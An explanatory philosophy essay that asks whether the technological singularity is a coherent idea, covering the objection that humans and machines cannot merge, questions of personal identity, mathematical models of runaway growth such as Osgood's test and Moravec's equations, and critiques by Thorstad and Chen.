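# Is the technological singularity a coherent idea? The objection from merging humans with machines

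## What is the technological singularity, and what is the merging objection?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life, usually because an intelligence greater than any human's is driving the change. The idea is closely tied to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. Many who predict a singularity add that humans will merge with the machines they build, and so will share in the change instead of only undergoing it. Critics of this claim argue that humans and machines are different kinds of things, and that nobody has explained how the two could become one.

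### From a conversation to a forecast

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He paraphrased the conversation without dating it or quoting anyone directly, so it is unclear whether the remark was von Neumann's and who used the word. The passage does not mention intelligent machines or merging humans with them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as 1/*x* has none when *x* is zero.

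The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea. Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then for many times the money they could probably build one to match a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. People could teach that machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would then develop explosively.

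Three years later, Good (1965) turned the sketch into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans would ever need to make. The explosion would then need no human help, and he expected it to leave human intelligence "far behind".

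According to TIME, the science-fiction writer and mathematics professor Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to Good's scenario in the 1980s. He set out the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, because without it accelerating technology would bring only "a glut of technical riches".

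The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted a profound transformation in human capability in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. In his 2024 sequel, he keeps the date and predicts that people will have joined their brains to artificial intelligence by then.

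### How merging moved to the centre

Vinge's paper names four ways the singularity might come about, not all of which involve merging humans with machines. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks and their users might wake up as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably count the users as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The intimate interface is the clearest case of a merger, though the awakened network would also include people.

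Vinge called the human-centred routes Intelligence Amplification. He thought they were very likely easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His more ambitious examples connected computers directly to the brain. He thought a link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million, though engineers would first need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a very large number of electrodes precisely. Even if every interface project failed, a superhuman computer would still bring about Vinge's singularity.

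Kurzweil shifted the emphasis to merging. In *The Singularity* (2001), he described the coming era as "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". Billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would pass through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. The boldest wording is on the dust jacket of the 2005 book, quoted in Coyne's *The singularity paradox* (2014): "That merging is the essence of the Singularity." In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, Kurzweil described people merging with AI as they extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in remote computers, and wrote that this event "is what I mean by the Singularity".

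Kurzweil has not always equated the Singularity with the merger. In a set of questions and answers about the 2005 book, he described an "intimate merger" between humanity and its technology but called it "just the precursor" to the Singularity. The Singularity would come once machine intelligence had begun to redesign itself so quickly that unenhanced humans could not follow. This is Good's explosion, except that some humans have had themselves enhanced in time. Kurzweil's texts of 2001 and 2024 and the dust jacket therefore support a critic who takes the singularity to *consist in* the merger, but the passage from the questions and answers counts against that reading.

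Other writers leave out the merger. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), used the word only for the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that people were using the word for two scenarios: one in which artificial intelligence surpasses us, and one in which our technology merges with our biology and produces posthumans. Posthumans are descended or developed from humans and have capacities far beyond those of any present human. The merging objection is about the posthuman scenario.

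### The objection in five lines

Critics rarely set their case out step by step. Here it is as a numbered argument, reconstructed from several of them, none of whom need accept every line:

1. A singularity requires humans and computers to merge.
2. To merge, humans must become machines or machines must become human.
3. A human cannot become a machine and still be there.
4. A machine cannot become human.
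5. So the predicted singularity cannot happen.

The computer scientist Erik Larson comes close to giving the whole argument in an interview that forms the basis of Mind Matters News' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won't Happen* (2024). Whoever wrote that headline assumed line 1. Larson himself denied that people are machines or computers, and that a machine comes alive by getting smarter, which gives some support to lines 3 and 4. He pointed out that no one can beat a calculator at arithmetic, yet a calculator has no feelings about how its owner treats it. The example shows that a machine can have skill without feeling, but it leaves open whether some other machine could have both.

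No author can be credited with confidence for the either-or in line 2. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* comes close with the phrase "merging with and then becoming our machines", but this covers only the human side of the choice, and "and then" places becoming a machine after merging with one. Larson's two denials cover both sides, but he does not claim there is no third way to merge. Line 2 may well be a premise that critics have mostly left unstated.

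As a piece of logic the argument is in order. Write S for "a singularity happens", M for "humans and computers merge", H for "humans become machines and are still there" and C for "machines become human". Then the lines run:

1. If S, then M.
2. If M, then H or C.
3. Not H.
4. Not C.
5. Therefore not S.

Premises 3 and 4 rule out both ways of merging, so by premise 2 there is no merger, and by premise 1 there is no singularity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

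That form depends on H having the same meaning in lines 2 and 3. If line 2 meant only that machines must replace humans, line 3 could be true and a merger could still happen, with nobody surviving it. So line 2 has to be about humans who become machines *and survive the change*. This is fair to Kurzweil, who promises that we ourselves will gain the new powers. It fits Vinge less well, because he hoped for survival but did not predict it.

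The strength of "cannot" in the conclusion depends on the premises, because an argument makes its conclusion no more necessary than its least necessary premise. If all four premises are true by the meaning of the words, or true in every possible circumstance, then the singularity is impossible in the strictest sense. If even one of them is only a fact about current technology, the critic has shown that the singularity will not happen while that fact lasts. That is still worth showing, but it would not show that anyone is confused.

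### Three charges under one word

Critics of the singularity call it "incoherent", "impossible" or "confused", but they don't always mean the same thing by these words. Sometimes they mean that the idea contradicts itself, as the idea of a married bachelor does. A bachelor is by definition an unmarried man, so we know without investigating that no one will ever find a married one. To show that the singularity is self-contradictory, a critic would have to derive both a statement and its denial from the prediction itself.

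A prediction can also fail by having no definite meaning. Suppose a prophet announces that some time next century "the age will turn over". This is not contradictory, but nobody could tell whether it had happened. Eden reports a worry of this kind about the singularity, because those who predict it disagree about whether the new intelligence will be a machine or a posthuman, and whether to expect an event or a period. This objection is the easiest to answer, at least in principle, because the prophet can always be more specific. Disagreement among predictions also does not show that any one of them is unclear.

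A forecast can also be coherent but false or improbable. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was consistent and definite enough to check, but the century ended without such a machine. Vinge's own forecast could also turn out to be false. If single neurons computed far more than most researchers believed, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think were right, he expected improvements in computer hardware to slow in the early 2000s, and the singularity might never come. Kurzweil calculates that a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. The slowdown has therefore not appeared, which modestly supports Vinge's forecast but has no bearing on whether a merger makes sense.

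Objections to the singularity are easy to mistake for one another. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, raises the question of whether connecting brains to programs that process information so differently would yield "an incoherent jumble". This worry is about signals and wiring, and the reviewer immediately grants that better hardware and software might resolve it. Larson accuses believers in superintelligence of a glaring philosophical error, which sounds like the charge of contradiction. But he also says that he would "bet the farm" against machines coming alive, which suggests that he considers it unlikely rather than contradictory. Coyne lists both impossibility and "category errors" among the critics' complaints. A category error treats a thing as if it belonged to a kind it does not belong to, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs.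 Philosophers disagree about whether such talk is meaningless or merely false, so that complaint can count as more than one kind of objection.

A critic cannot bring the first two charges against the same statement, because a statement with no definite content cannot contradict itself. A critic can instead take the possible meanings one at a time and argue that each clear one fails. This takes more work than calling the idea incoherent, and the merging objection applies to only one of those meanings.

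### Identity, essence and material

Lines 3 and 4 depend largely on the verb "become", which has two common uses. It can mean that something changes but continues to exist, as when a student becomes a doctor, or that something ceases to exist and is replaced by something else, as when a log becomes ash. The critic who asserts line 3 holds that a human could become a machine only in the second sense.

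Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, from exact likeness. Two copies of this morning's newspaper may be exactly alike, but they are still two newspapers. A banana that ripens from green to yellow changes a good deal but remains the same banana. Identity does not come in degrees, as likeness does. It is also transitive: if A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. A machine with all of someone's memories, opinions and turns of phrase would be very like that person, but it might not be that person, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to live through the singularity.

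An essential property is one that a thing cannot lose without ceasing to exist. A wooden table can survive losing its varnish, but not losing all its wood in a fire. The question for line 3 is whether being a living human organism is essential to each of us. Animalists say it is, because each of us is an organism and lasts only as long as that organism does. Patternists say that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. We cannot tell which view is right from the meaning of "human", as we can tell from the meaning of "bachelor" that a bachelor is unmarried. A critic who finds a contradiction in line 3 is therefore adding a theory of what we are, and the charge of contradiction is only as good as that theory.

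The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Coyne quotes, stated patternism bluntly in 1988: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He argued that by middle age the body has probably replaced every atom it began with, so what has lasted must be the pattern. This is a reason to doubt that a person is a particular collection of atoms, but it isn't a reason to doubt animalism, because organisms also survive the steady replacement of their atoms. An animalist can accept everything Moravec says about the turnover and still hold that the animal is what lasted.

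The last piece of background is the claim that a mind can run on different materials, much as people can play the same game of chess with wooden pieces or on a screen. Vinge reports that people at a workshop in August 1992 generally agreed with this, though the organisers had called the event "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", so it probably attracted few doubters. Kurzweil supports the claim by comparing a mind to a picture file, which looks and works the same on a floppy disk, a CD or a flash drive as long as the ones and zeros come in the same order. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes this comparison from the 2024 book. The comparison works only if a mind is like a file in the relevant ways, which Larson disputes.

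Even if we accept the comparison, it does little to show that a person would survive in silicon. Copying the picture to a second drive produces two files that are exactly alike. If minds are like that, then silicon can support a mind of the same *kind* as mine, but whether that mind would be mine remains open. So a person can believe that machines will one day think and feel and still hold line 3. They can also hold line 4, since a machine might think just as we do without being human, if being human means belonging to a certain biological species.

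## Can growth run away without contradiction?

Every version of the singularity includes a claim about growth. If that claim contradicted itself, the prediction would fail and critics would not need the merging objection. It is natural to suspect a contradiction, because some forecasts describe a process that completes infinitely many steps by a fixed date, which sounds impossible.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

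The simplest case is the speed explosion, in which faster machines shorten the time needed to build still faster ones. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose engineers double computing speed every two years, and then machines as capable as the engineers take over the job. Each doubling still requires two years of work. But after the first doubling the machines work twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on:

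2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, the machines are 2ⁿ times faster and 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. Ten doublings make them 1,024 times faster after 3.996 years. All of the infinitely many doublings happen before the four years are up. If a doubling finishes after *t* years, the machines then run at 4/(4 − *t*) times their starting speed, a function with a mathematical singularity at *t* = 4.

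This is not contradictory. Infinitely many stages can fit into a finite time if they shrink fast enough. Zeno's runner covers half the track, then half of what remains, and so on, yet finishes in a finite time. The model would become contradictory only if we added that there was a last doubling, or that the machines had a particular finite speed at the four-year mark. It does not define what happens at that moment or afterwards.

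Physical limits would stop the series short of infinity. If nothing could run more than about a million times faster than the first machines, the process would end after twenty doublings, roughly two minutes before the four years were up. A limit on how quickly machines can be built would instead slow the series down. If each new generation took at least a day to build, the first ten doublings would go as before, but the eleventh would take a day instead of seventeen hours, and so would every later one. The times would no longer add up to a finite total, so the speed would be finite at every date, though it would keep doubling daily until it met some other limit.

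Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics, or even just a finite supply of energy, would eventually stop the doublings, but he thinks speed and intelligence might still rise far beyond the human range. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that physics will probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense, though he notes that some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow infinite computation in a finite time. Infinite growth is therefore probably impossible in our universe, but that does not make the idea contradictory.

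### How fast is fast enough?

The speed explosion assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. In 1999 Kurzweil and Moravec tried other assumptions in an exchange that Kurzweil later published in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a dialogue with the transhumanist Max More. Let *V* be computing power and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computers produce the new knowledge, then knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power or, leaving out constants, d*W*/d*t* = *V*. How fast they grow then depends on how much computing power a given amount of knowledge makes possible.

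Kurzweil first assumed *V* = *W*. Then d*W*/d*t* = *W*, and if *W* starts at 1 the solution is *W* = *e*ᵗ. This is ordinary exponential growth, in which *W* doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date. Kurzweil then let spending on computers grow exponentially as well, and called the result a double exponential. The solution he printed has *t*² in the exponent and does not solve his equation. The correct solution is a double exponential, as he said, and it is also finite at every date.

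Moravec thought *V* = *W* too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, while a better circuit might double the number of components on a chip. Four inventions that each double computing power would together multiply it by sixteen. So he tried *V* = exp(*W*), which gives:

d*W*/d*t* = exp(*W*)

exp(−*W*) d*W* = d*t*

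−exp(−*W*) = *t*, with the zero of time chosen to remove the constant

*V* = exp(*W*) = −1/*t*

Here *t* is negative and counts up towards zero. Computing power is 0.1 at *t* = −10, 1 at *t* = −1 and 1,000 at *t* = −0.001, and it becomes infinite at *t* = 0. Moravec remarked that an observer around *t* = −1 might mistake the curve for an exponential.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec called this assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But a much weaker assumption also produces a singularity. Suppose the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, *W*. Then total computing power is *V* = *W*², and knowledge that starts at 1 follows *W* = 1/(1 − *t*), which is infinite at *t* = 1. Moravec added a constant for steady human work and got *W* = tan *t*, which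 is infinite at *t* = π/2. He had expected the region between *V* = *W* and *V* = *W*² to be tame, but admitted he found it hard to analyse.

A test that the mathematician W. F. Osgood published in 1898 settles these cases. As Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, state it, suppose that d*W*/d*t* = *f*(*W*) and that *f* is always positive. Then *W* becomes infinite in finite time exactly when this integral is finite:

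*T* = ∫ d*W* / *f*(*W*), taken from the starting value of *W* to infinity

When it is finite, *T* is also the time at which the blow-up happens. The reasoning is the same as for the series of doublings. At level *W*, knowledge grows at the rate *f*(*W*), so a small gain d*W* takes a time d*W*/*f*(*W*). The integral adds up the times for all the gains. (Osgood's name is also attached to a condition for an equation to have only one solution, the subject of Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Osgood criterion*.)

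If *f*(*W*) = *W* log *W*, *W* must start above 1, because log 1 is zero and *W* would not grow. The integral of 1/(*W* log *W*) is log log *W*, which rises extremely slowly but without limit, so *T* is infinite and there is no singularity. If *W* starts at *e*, it follows exp(*e*ᵗ), which has 65 digits after five units of time but is still finite. Squaring the logarithm makes *T* finite, because the integral of 1/(*W* (log *W*)²) from *e* to infinity is exactly 1. *T* is also finite if *f*(*W*) is *W* to the power 1 + ε, however small ε is, because the integral starting from 1 is 1/ε.

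| d*W*/d*t* | *W* starts at | *W* at time *t* | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* | 1 | exp(*t*) | never |
| *W* log *W* | *e* | exp(exp(*t*)) | never |
| *W* (log *W*)² | *e* | exp(1/(1 − *t*)) | at *t* = 1 |
| *W* to the power 1 + ε | 1 | (1 − ε*t*) to the power −1/ε | at *t* = 1/ε |
| *W*² | 1 | 1/(1 − *t*) | at *t* = 1 |
| exp(*W*) | 0 | −log(1 − *t*) | at *t* = 1 |

Moravec worked out most of these cases himself four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He also found that multiplying by further logarithms, each the log of the one before, produces triple and quadruple exponentials but never a singularity.

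The dividing line is too fine to locate by measurement. Suppose the time unit is a year. With an exponent of exactly 1, knowledge grows forever at the same percentage rate. With an exponent of 1.01, knowledge becomes infinite after a century. The only difference an observer would see is that each doubling of knowledge multiplies the rate of progress by 2.014 instead of 2.

These equations treat progress as continuous, whereas AI developers improve their systems in separate rounds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this makes a singularity much harder to get. Let *A* stand for a system's capability, and suppose each round adds *A*² to it. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each round takes a year, capability is still finite in every year, whereas in the continuous version it becomes infinite after one year. A singularity requires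 the rounds to shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Even tiny gains can then be enough. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* to the power 1.01 of a year and adds only 1/*n*, capability becomes infinite after about a hundred years. But if the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year, no gain per round, however large, produces a singularity.

Training a model or building a chip factory takes some minimum time, so rounds of research cannot become arbitrarily short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes a more likely path. Progress starts as exponential growth at the speed of human research, accelerates as machines take over the research, settles into faster exponential growth once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and then levels off.

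Exponential growth never becomes infinite in finite time, but most people who predict a technological singularity don't claim that it will. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists infinite progress in finite time as one meaning of the term but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also complains that the word has tempted readers to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Kurzweil told More that he assumed the formulas "stop just short" of infinity. The surge he predicts only has to outpace unaided humans, which ordinary exponential growth can do.

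### An explosion with no infinity in it

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion does not need infinity at all. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. In outline, he argues:

a. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.

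b. Barring defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards.

c. Barring defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that.

d. So, barring defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon" within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. He does not count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial.

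He supports (a) by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to do it faster. He supports (b) by arguing that engineers can usually improve a method once it works. Biological reproduction is his example of an exception, because better sex does not produce more intelligent babies, but he thinks machine learning and artificial evolution can both be extended.

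Most of the dispute is about (c), which depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Suppose instead that the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Both sequences are consistent, and they start with the same step, so a critic of (c) has to argue about the returns to intelligence and can't rely on the charge of incoherence.

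Chalmers also measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine with no inner life could therefore satisfy every premise, so Larson's unfeeling calculator is not a counterexample. Some critics doubt that general intelligence exists. Chalmers restates the argument for them using a narrower ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second ability that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. He admits it is an open question how far other abilities would rise too, and wisdom and happiness might not rise with them.

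### What would it look like from inside?

Hutter, a computer scientist who accepts most of Chalmers's analysis, imagines a society of simulated people living in a simulated world. If faster hardware speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, they experience no change. They could detect the speedup only by looking out at our world, which would seem to slow down and finally stop. In the four-year speed explosion, each doubling takes two years of the machines' own time, so the simulated people live through twenty years in ten doublings, while less than four years pass for us. The doublings continue without limit, so they would experience an endless future before our four years were over.

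People on the outside would not see much either. At first they could record events in the simulated world and replay them slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter suggests that the activity might eventually look like random noise, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. He asks whether an explosion of intelligence has happened if neither group experiences one.

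Hutter uses this to distinguish speed from intelligence, and it is a good reason to do so. A chess program that finds the same moves in half the time is faster but not obviously a better player. But it is a poor reason to call the speed explosion incoherent, because people outside can still measure a speed that those inside may not notice, just as someone on a platform can time a smooth, windowless train.

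Hutter points out that whether growth runs to infinity can depend on how it is measured. Suppose that perfect chess counts as an intelligence of 1, and that at time *t* the best program has an intelligence of *t*. It reaches perfection at *t* = 1 and nothing dramatic happens. But if we score the same programs as 1/(1 − intelligence), their scores become infinite at *t* = 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a more practical case: when a system stops making errors, the average time between its errors becomes infinite, while its reliability only reaches 100%. A curve that runs to infinity can therefore describe an unremarkable event, so a forecaster who offers one has to explain why the quantity it plots matters.

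### A singularity whose date has passed

One forecast of this mathematical kind has already reached its predicted date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. The formula gives the population in year *t* as 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, and they gave the date as Friday the 13th.

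Later models make the mechanism behind the formula explicit. In one by Andrey Korotayev, which Sandberg describes, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people multiplied by the existing level of technology, and better technology allows the Earth to feed more people. If population keeps pace with what technology can support, technology grows at a rate proportional to its own square. This is the same relationship as Moravec's *V* = *W*², with people in place of computers.

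For a while the population was larger than the formula predicted. At the start of 1975 there were about 4 billion people, compared with a predicted 3.6 billion. By 2000 the population was smaller than predicted, at 6.1 billion rather than 6.9 billion, and at the start of 2020 it was fewer than 8 billion rather than about 27 billion. The formula gives some 60 trillion for the day before the singularity. The predicted date of the singularity has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. Sandberg reports one explanation for the shortfall, from the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, which is that parents had moved from having many children to investing more in a few.

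In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the episode as a warning. He points out that many quantities grow explosively for a time and then follow an S-curve, which rises steeply, bends and flattens. Demographers he cites expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling. While there is plenty of room, the curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential, so the early data do not show where the ceiling is.

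Korotayev has also fitted hyperbolas to lists of milestones in the history of life and technology. A list by the physicist Alexander Panov gives a singular date near 2027, and one based on work by Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis gives a date near 2029. Korotayev reads such dates as turning points, after which the long acceleration gives way to slowing down, and does not expect anything to become infinite. On that reading, von Foerster's formula did not fail completely, since population growth did change character, though several decades before the predicted date. However, a close fit to such a list is weak evidence about the next few years, because someone has to choose the milestones. Hutter warns of this kind of selection in Kurzweil's charts.

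Sandberg defends such models in a similar way. An equation can describe a process well for centuries and still break down near its singularity, where something the modeller left out becomes dominant. The singular date is therefore a sign that the growth must change before then, but it doesn't show whether the change will be a leap to machine intelligence or a fall in the birth rate.

### The case against the growth assumptions

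Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely, not that its proponents contradict themselves. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a clear idea and that machines might approach the human level, and he says his objections do not make an explosion physically impossible. He wants extraordinary evidence for an intelligence explosion because the claim is extraordinary, and he offers four further reasons to doubt it.

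Thorstad's strongest evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. Thorstad uses this against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 modelled the rate of progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty falls in proportion to it, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own square and becomes infinite in a finite time. Bostrom based the falling difficulty on Moore's law, but the eighteenfold rise in research suggests that difficulty increased.

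The figures are less damaging than they look, because the researchers were human. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times. Had the researchers been programs running on the chips, their speed would have risen far more than the eighteenfold increase in effort required. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* draws on recent economic models to give the general condition for runaway growth. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI researchers, so that a more efficient program supplies more labour from the same hardware. The rate at which *A* grows is then proportional to *A* to the power 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model, *A* becomes infinite in a finite time whenever λ is greater than β. Thorstad has good evidence that β is above zero, but his conclusion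 needs β to be at least as large as λ.

The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a procedure can go infinitely fast but the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Building factories and generating power could be that slow tenth, and the three-million-fold calculation ignores them. The transhumanist More raised a similar worry with Kurzweil: companies take years to reorganise around new tools, and the slower parts of society hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil replied that people adopt each new technology sooner than the last, and that even the Great Depression barely disturbed the long-term trend. This helps answer the worry about habits and institutions, but does little to answer the one about how long it takes to build a factory. Still, if a bottleneck capped AI research at ten times the human rate, the world would get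 a decade of progress every year. That would fall short of the explosion Thorstad argues against, but it might well transform human life.

Thorstad adds that physical constraints, such as heat and the size of atoms, will slow any path to better machines. His last argument is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponentially more computing produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that linear gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in odds. Thorstad might reply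 that odds of winning are no more obviously a measure of intelligence than Elo is, and he would be right, so the example supports neither side.

In response to this criticism from philosophers, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* grants that the most extreme take-offs are highly improbable, but argues it is credible that self-improving AI could change enough in a short time to matter for safety. This seems about right, because Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that must continue through many orders of magnitude, and much weaker against a short burst.

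Recent measurements show rapid growth but don't establish what kind. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of about 13 a year. The cost therefore halves roughly every three months, which is an exponential decline if the rate is steady. Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests on one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 the best score rose from 169 to 174, above the earlier trend. But a linear rise on an index may be exponential on another scale, as with Elo ratings, and one score above the trend doesn't establish a faster trend.

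More data of this sort would not decide whether a singularity lies ahead, because Osgood's integral runs to infinity and any record covers only a finite stretch. Growth could slow down or speed up beyond that stretch. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recommends also tracking the length of each round of improvement, and suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report it. Rounds that kept getting shorter would be evidence of an approaching explosion. If they settled at some minimum length, growth could still be very fast, but a true singularity could not occur while that minimum held.

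## Does the word "singularity" mean anything definite?

A growth equation has a definite meaning whether or not anything in the world obeys it. The word "singularity" is not tied to any one equation, and some critics doubt that it is tied to anything. In 2023 the philosopher Melvin Chen turned this doubt into an argument for giving up the concept. He points out that nobody has found a definition everyone accepts, and that writers tend to explain the singularity with ideas that are just as obscure, such as superhumanity. Whatever the word means, he argues, those who use it face a trilemma, a choice among three unwelcome options:

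- If the word is literal, it names a mathematical artefact, which turns up in theories but probably never in nature.
- If the word is a metaphor, the data do not favour a singularity over growth that levels off.
- If the word is neither, it is nonsense, and so is every claim that uses it.

He means the claims that a singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act to make it beneficial or at least harmless.

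### The literal reading

One of Chen's examples is water spiralling down a drain. A rough formula gives its speed as *c*/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the centre and *c* is a constant, so water one centimetre from the centre moves ten times as fast as water ten centimetres away. At the centre the formula makes the speed infinite. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so the formula must leave something out. Chen thinks any model in which technology becomes infinite at a definite date must also leave something out.

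Chen is right about infinity, but few people who predict a singularity expect infinite growth. He therefore makes a separate objection to Chalmers, who thinks growth might stop short of infinity but still go far beyond human levels. Chen calls this account "quasi-literal" and argues that Chalmers is describing an artefact if he means infinity, and is otherwise using a metaphor and has to answer the objections to it.

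Chen's own example suggests otherwise. Someone who says that water speeds up enormously near a drain is stating a literal fact about speeds, even though the formula fails at the centre. Chalmers's claim is also literal. In his 2012 reply to critics, he defines a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", which involves no infinity. His argument also requires each generation of machines to beat the last by at least some fixed amount, so a series of shrinking gains that levels off would not qualify.

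Chen has a better case when he says the literal sense keeps attracting people. Chalmers recalls being fascinated by the idea of all human history converging on a single point, which he once thought was crucial to the singularity. He is a little disappointed that the idea has become less prominent in later discussions, though his definition is clear without it.

Chen's three options are also incomplete, because scientists and engineers often borrow a word for its associations and then give it a literal meaning of its own. The computer mouse got its name from a metaphor, but a customer who asks for one is speaking literally. If Chalmers has given "singularity" a literal meaning in this way, his use of the word is not mathematical, metaphorical or nonsensical.

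### Two curves through the same points

Chen thinks most believers use the word loosely, to mean a technological upheaval that transforms human life. He thinks they rely on what Amnon Eden and three colleagues called the Argument from Acceleration. According to this argument, technology has long been advancing faster and faster, and we have good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades. If it does, it will radically transform our bodies, minds and societies, so such a transformation is likely.

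Chen objects that the same data also fit an S-curve. Philosophers call a hypothesis underdetermined when the evidence fits a rival equally well. This is a fault in the evidence and doesn't show that the hypothesis lacks meaning. Six heads in ten tosses, for example, fits both a fair coin and a slightly biased one, but the word "biased" still has a meaning, and more tosses could help show which coin it is. Chen also says that the exponential and the S-curve are mathematically incompatible, which they could not be if one of them had no content.

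Chen also thinks technology is more likely to follow an S-curve. A species multiplies until it reaches the limits of its niche, and he sees no reason why technology should be different. But the Argument from Acceleration requires only several more decades of acceleration. An S-curve can stay steep for that long, so the transformation could happen even if Chen is right, unless he can show that the ceiling is low.

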